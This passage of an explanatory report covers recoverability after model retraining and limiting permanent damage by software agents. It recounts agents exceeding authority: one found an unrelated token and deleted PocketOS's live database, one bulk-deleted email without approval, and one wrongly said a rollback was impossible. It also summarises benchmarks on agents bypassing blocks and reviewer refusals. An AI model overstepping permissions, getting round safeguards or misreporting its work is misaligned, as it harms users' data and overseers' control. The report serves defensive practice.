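The evidence for either kind of decline is thin. Konduru's experiments did not include long training or repeated rounds. The model that stayed at 77% unsafe answers had been corrected with data that was weak from the start, and it responded much better to other data, so this result is not strong evidence that the model was unteachable. Huang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite of a decline, since a model relearned earlier lessons more quickly.

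A proper test would train copies of one model for one, two, four and eight rounds, apply the same correction to each, and compare their improvement with that of a copy that had not gone through those rounds. If training made the model less teachable, the copies would improve less after more rounds, across several kinds of correction. To test for a loss of recoverability, researchers would have to keep the original model for comparison without letting the repair method use it.

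Physicists use "irreversible" in another sense, for a process that would look different played backwards. Training is irreversible in this sense too, because a parameter that starts far from its best value drifts towards it and is extremely unlikely to drift back. Reloading a checkpoint still restores the old parameters, since it doesn't require running the training in reverse. A process that looks the same in both directions can also lose information about its past. In a simple model, one example is a parameter that has settled and only jitters around its best value. After enough steps, you can't tell from its position where it began.

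### Losing less in the first place

Developers can reduce the need for repairs by choosing a training method that changes the model's existing behaviour less. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming, then measured changes in 15 aspects of their behaviour, such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers shifted them by 1.5. In two of the models, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the supervised fine-tuning shift from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty also limited improvements, so it only helps if the original behaviour is worth keeping.

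The choice of training examples also affects how well a model stays safe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,000 harmless examples out of 15,000. They ranked the examples by the size of their gradients, which measures how strongly each example would change the model's parameters. Before this training, attempts to get harmful answers from Qwen 2.5, one of the models, succeeded 2.1% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 18.4% of the time with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with examples whose gradients were close to the median. Many of the large-gradient examples required very short answers, whereas the model usually gave long ones. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the model learned slightly less of its new task.

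### A procedure for developers

1. **Save a checkpoint before every round of training.** For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the new behaviour is in a removable module, keep the module separate and don't merge it into the model. Reloading a checkpoint brings back the old behaviour exactly, including its faults, so it can't show that the old objective was right.

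2. **Keep the raw preference data.** Store each comparison, the instructions people received and both of the answers they saw, as well as the reward model trained on them. If the assumption about how people judged the answers turns out to be wrong, developers can then train a new reward model on a better one. However, the stored comparisons can't settle anything that they left open when people made them.

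3. **Record how the model behaves.** Save its output probabilities on a fixed set of prompts before each round of training. If the checkpoint is lost, developers can still use these records to calculate the recoverability factor of a repair. A score of 1 means only that the two models agree on those prompts.

4. **Test restored behaviour on cases that the retraining didn't use.** Zhang and colleagues removed test questions that were too similar to their training data. As with safe crossings of a hazard, a clean record doesn't rule out a small risk. After 1,900 independent questions without an unsafe answer, the true rate could still be about 0.16%, and after only 44, which is all that Huang and colleagues had for one of their tests, almost 7%.

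5. **Check what the model can relearn.** Huang and colleagues advise against judging a model by its behaviour alone. Elcock and colleagues found that some behaviour partly recovered late in training while the model's internal state moved even further from the original. Developers can take a copy of the restored model, train it briefly on the unwanted behaviour and compare it with a model that never had that behaviour. If the copy picks it up much faster, the retraining has only hidden it. If both learn at the same speed, that rules out a residue only for the data in the test, and a model that has kept the behaviour in another form could still pass.

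## Limiting permanent damage by deployed software agents

Reloading a checkpoint restores an earlier version of a model, but it does not recover files the model has since deleted or recall messages it has since sent. Many companies now give language-model agents access to databases, email accounts and payment systems. Whether an agent's mistake in these systems is permanent depends on what the agent has access to and which copies of the data are kept where it cannot reach them.

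### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026):

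1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it came across a login credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. For this it needed an API token, a key that lets one program give orders to another. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation.
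4. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so these disappeared too. The newest other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

Crane restored the old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. At that point, Crane believed three months of data were gone.

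Railway later confirmed to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had restored the data the agent deleted. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, explains that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. The deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Whichever copy Railway used had survived the agent's request.

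Railway's staff recovered the data, but PocketOS by itself could only have restored its data from three months earlier. Nobody could recover the working time lost during the outage, which lasted more than 30 hours according to Euronews's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

### The same deletion with a different outcome

Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had sent the same kind of request and deleted the wrong volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asked for any copy from before the deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. If Railway kept disaster backups of every volume, a copy may have existed, but the customer could not access it. The customer would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion if they had made it on Railway's website.

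Recoverability depends on the agent, its permissions, the backups and the people who can restore them. A deletion is reversible if somebody can restore a backup that the agent has no permission to change, but it may be permanent if the agent can delete the backup too. If two backups each fail to restore one time in 20, independently of each other, both will fail one time in 400. But if one access token can delete both, the second backup gives no protection against an agent that holds the token.

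In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent deleted email in bulk after losing the instruction to wait for approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same workflow had run without trouble on a test inbox for weeks, and Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. The screenshot Willison describes includes a command to "trash" everything older than a certain date, so the messages may have stayed recoverable until the mail service emptied the trash folder.

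### How often agents exceed their authority

Nobody had authorized either deletion. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark for measuring how often agents take unauthorized actions. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the instruction doesn't cover. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there.

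The software leaves the forbidden action technically possible, always offers a permitted way to finish the task, and puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. A simulated user answers if the agent asks, and refuses anything out of bounds. The experiment covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

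Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Finishing the task was no sign of staying within bounds, since 19.1% of the completed runs also contained a violation. Several comparisons suggest what does and doesn't matter:

| Comparison | Violations (%) | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3 | High: 19.1 |
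| Forbidden action does direct harm | Yes: 17.9 | No: 20.8 |
| Source of pressure | Planted malicious instruction: 17.6 | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5 |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0 | No: 21.6 |

The difference between harmful and harmless violations could be due to chance, so a designer can't assume that an agent will be more careful when the stakes are higher. The difference between runs in which the agent asked a question and runs in which it didn't was clear, and it remained after the team adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways, and one in seven of those runs still contained a violation.

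A violation in this study can be reversible. For example, an agent might use the user's account to add a reaction to a proposed code change without permission, which the user can undo with a click. The team also built every task around a temptation, so the 19.2% is not the rate in ordinary use. On the other hand, the count leaves out violations the team did not list in advance, and the tasks were short.

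Agents can usually complete their tasks without exceeding their authorization. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 648 test cases, each with a permitted route and an attractive unauthorized shortcut. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without a violation.

### Finished tasks with hidden damage

A user may not notice damage if the agent has done what they asked. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a script that appends one file to another and still works when run repeatedly. The agent's script prevents repeated appending by emptying the source file. The merged file is correct, but the user has lost the original.

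Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 150 tasks, each with one automatic test for success and another for a particular kind of harm. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers reworded each task until an agent caused harm while completing it, then kept the best 150 of the 1,046 resulting tasks. The models they used to create the tasks were weaker than the ones they tested, so the results do show that stronger models still cause harm in the same situations.

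OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), a report on the model's safety, describes a test in which an agent meets an obstacle during a task, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the obstacle in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it looked for another key after a credential problem. OpenAI's test mostly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out the safeguards that the company adds to its products.

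### Sorting actions by how to undo them

Operators can start by listing what the agent can do, including with any keys it might find, and then write down who could undo each action and how long they would have to do so.

| Action | Who can undo it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | The agent or any colleague | As long as the history exists |
| Deleting a volume with a 48-hour delay | Anyone who manages the account | 48 hours |
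| Deleting a volume at once, with a copy elsewhere | Whoever controls the copy | Until the copy expires |
| Paying a bill | The recipient, or sometimes the bank | It varies |
| Posting or emailing private data | Nobody | – |

A command's name isn't enough to determine which row it belongs in. Before the PocketOS incident, deleting a volume on Railway's website belonged in the second row, while deleting one through the API belonged in the third row at best. Everyday language can be just as misleading. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to use commands that destroy data.

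An agent that learns from experience which actions it can undo would have to try some actions before knowing whether they are reversible, so for a live database it is better to list the reversible ones by hand.

Narrower permissions prevent an agent from taking some actions at all. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, whereas Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make clear which one to choose. If the token in the file had covered only a test project, the agent could not have used it to delete the live volume.

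### Staging changes and delaying deletions

Staging means collecting the agent's changes in a draft that takes effect only when someone releases it. On Railway's website, for example, a user can add a service or remove a database, then review the list of changes and discard any of them before pressing "deploy". Staging protects only against changes that go through it, and the PocketOS agent bypassed it by sending its request straight to the API.

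Even when an action can't be held as a draft, its permanent effects can often be delayed. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that since the incident, deletions through the API also become final only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting the backups too. With these delays, PocketOS could have undone the same request itself within two days.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A missing live database is obvious within minutes, but a deletion on Friday afternoon that causes no outage becomes final on Sunday afternoon, perhaps before anyone is back at work. Operators should send a notice of each pending deletion to a person, and make sure the agent can't cancel the delay or delete the notice. The delay applies only to deletions, so the agent can still destroy a volume's data by overwriting it.

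### Recording what the agent replaced

To make an agent's change reversible, the software has to save the old value before the agent writes the new one, in a place the agent can't write to. A log entry that reads "changed price of item 12" isn't enough, because it leaves out the old price. Many databases already keep a log of every change. An operator who has a full copy of the database and the log since that copy was made can rebuild the database as it was a minute before the mistake, while restoring from a nightly copy alone can lose up to a day's work.

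That weekend, PocketOS relied on the payment company's records, calendars and email confirmations to rebuild its bookings. None of these was intended for recovery, each held only part of the bookings, and the agent had no access to any of them. Rebuilding was slow and incomplete, and Crane expected correcting the payment records alone to take weeks.

A change also gets harder to undo as more later actions depend on it. Suppose an agent sets a price of 10 dollars instead of 100 and three customers buy the item before anyone notices. Correcting the price is easy, but someone must still decide what the three customers owe. The log should therefore record which later actions used the changed value.

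An agent's explanation of its actions cannot replace a log of them. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Live Science cautions that models generate such explanations from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents sometimes tell users what they want to hear.

### Asking before the rest

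Operators should reserve human approval for the irreversible actions that remain after these steps. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and 1% of them are irreversible, a person reviews five requests a day instead of 500. The theorems on mentors are also meant to keep the number of questions low, but they assume that the mentor knows the right answer. A person who sees only a request to delete volume "3d2c42fb" can't tell whether it holds test data or the company's live database. The request has to show what the volume contains and whether a copy exists.

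OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
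| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by about 80%, but its disclosures and unauthorized messages by less than 40%. It did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's disclosures at all. The policy helped much less with disclosures, which are the hardest to repair, than with payments. One possible reason is that an agent can easily recognise a payment as a point to stop, but can disclose something in the middle of an ordinary reply.

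A policy of this kind is only text that the model reads. PocketOS had project rules against destructive commands, and Yue had told the agent to wait. It is safer to have separate software block the action until a person approves it. In some OpenAI products, a second model reviews risky commands before they run. According to the developer site Tenten, OpenAI found unintended behaviour in 22.0% of computer-use tests with GPT-5.6 Sol alone and 4.3% with this review. In OpenAI's test of how models respond when the reviewer refuses a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by attempting something similar, while GPT-6 Astra did not try to in any run.

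An agent has no reason to ask the user before making a mistake it doesn't notice. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement published by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model had usually tried to redirect the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. Most cases occurred when users had given the agent full access, without automatic review or a sandbox (a closed-off area outside which the agent can't change anything). A sandbox would have limited the damage even if nobody had foreseen this particular error.

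### Rehearsing the restoration

Operators often don't learn whether their backups are usable until they need them. Crane learned after the deletion that the backups were on the deleted volume. More than 30 hours later, Railway still had not said whether it could recover the data.

Recovery can also go better than expected. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. An operator who had practised rollbacks would not have needed to ask the agent whether one was possible.

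A useful rehearsal answers three questions:

- **What can the agent's keys destroy?** On a throwaway copy of the system, use every key that the agent could find to try to delete the data and all the backups. Whatever survives is the real backup.
- **How old are the restored data?** Compare the newest record in the restored copy with the live system. At PocketOS, the answer would have been three months.
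- **How long does it take, and who has to help?** If only the hosting company can restore the data, get its promised response time in writing.

Backups should be restored to a separate place, because restoring can itself do damage. Railway warns in its documentation that restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, although it keeps the previous volume. Its *Point-in-time recovery* feature creates a new service instead, so an operator can check the result while the live system keeps running. Railway also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the database separately to protect against this.

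The evidence for rehearsals comes from individual cases like these. Researchers could easily run a controlled comparison by giving the same simulated deletion to teams that have practised and teams that haven't, then measuring how much data each team recovers and how fast.

### What nobody can take back

A backup protects against losing information but not against someone else getting it. In the AuthorizationBench task with the programming error, one agent published confidential code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. The user can delete the reply but not the copies that readers or search engines have made, and no command can make the code confidential again.

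Sometimes the owner can make disclosed information useless. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, for example, but it can't replace a medical history or an unpublished design. Disclosures of irreplaceable information may be a large part of the problem, since Cao and colleagues found that the legal rule most often at stake when agents overstepped was data minimisation, which requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need.

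The safest approach is to prevent any one agent from both reading private data and sending messages to outsiders. If a task requires both, the agent can draft the message for a person to send. For payments, a spending limit caps the loss even if the recipient refuses to return the money. With a limit of $200 a day and a weekly check of the accounts, an agent can lose at most $1,400 before someone notices.

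### What incident reports show about frequency

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, and its details help others prevent it. Railway, for example, changed its API within days of the PocketOS deletion. But incident reports alone can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went well. OpenAI spoke of "a handful" of reports about deleted home folders. Five such cases would be a serious defect in 10,000 runs but very rare in 100 million.

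Whether an incident becomes known also depends on who reports it. Crane's post reached newspapers around the world, while the forum thread about the same kind of deletion got one reply. Users would hardly ever report the hidden damage in VeriHarm-Bench, because they believe the task went well.

Incident records can be wrong about whether damage is permanent, since people usually write them before anyone knows what can be restored. The OECD's entry on PocketOS (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway restored the data. According to another OECD entry, the agent in the email case deleted hundreds of messages, but *Incident 1542* (2026) in the AI Incident Database reports only that it tried to delete emails. A researcher counting permanent losses has to check each case again some weeks later.

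Surveys give only a rough measure of how often agents exceed their permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 53% of organisations said their agents do so occasionally or sometimes, and only 8% said they never do. Organisations with one violation a year or one a day could both answer "sometimes", and neither would report violations it hadn't noticed.

The best estimates of how often agents misbehave come from a known number of ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent. A model checked the runs for misaligned behaviour. Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI calls the overall rate very low, but it warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users. The flags also cover all kinds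 of misaligned behaviour, so they don't show how often an agent causes permanent damage.
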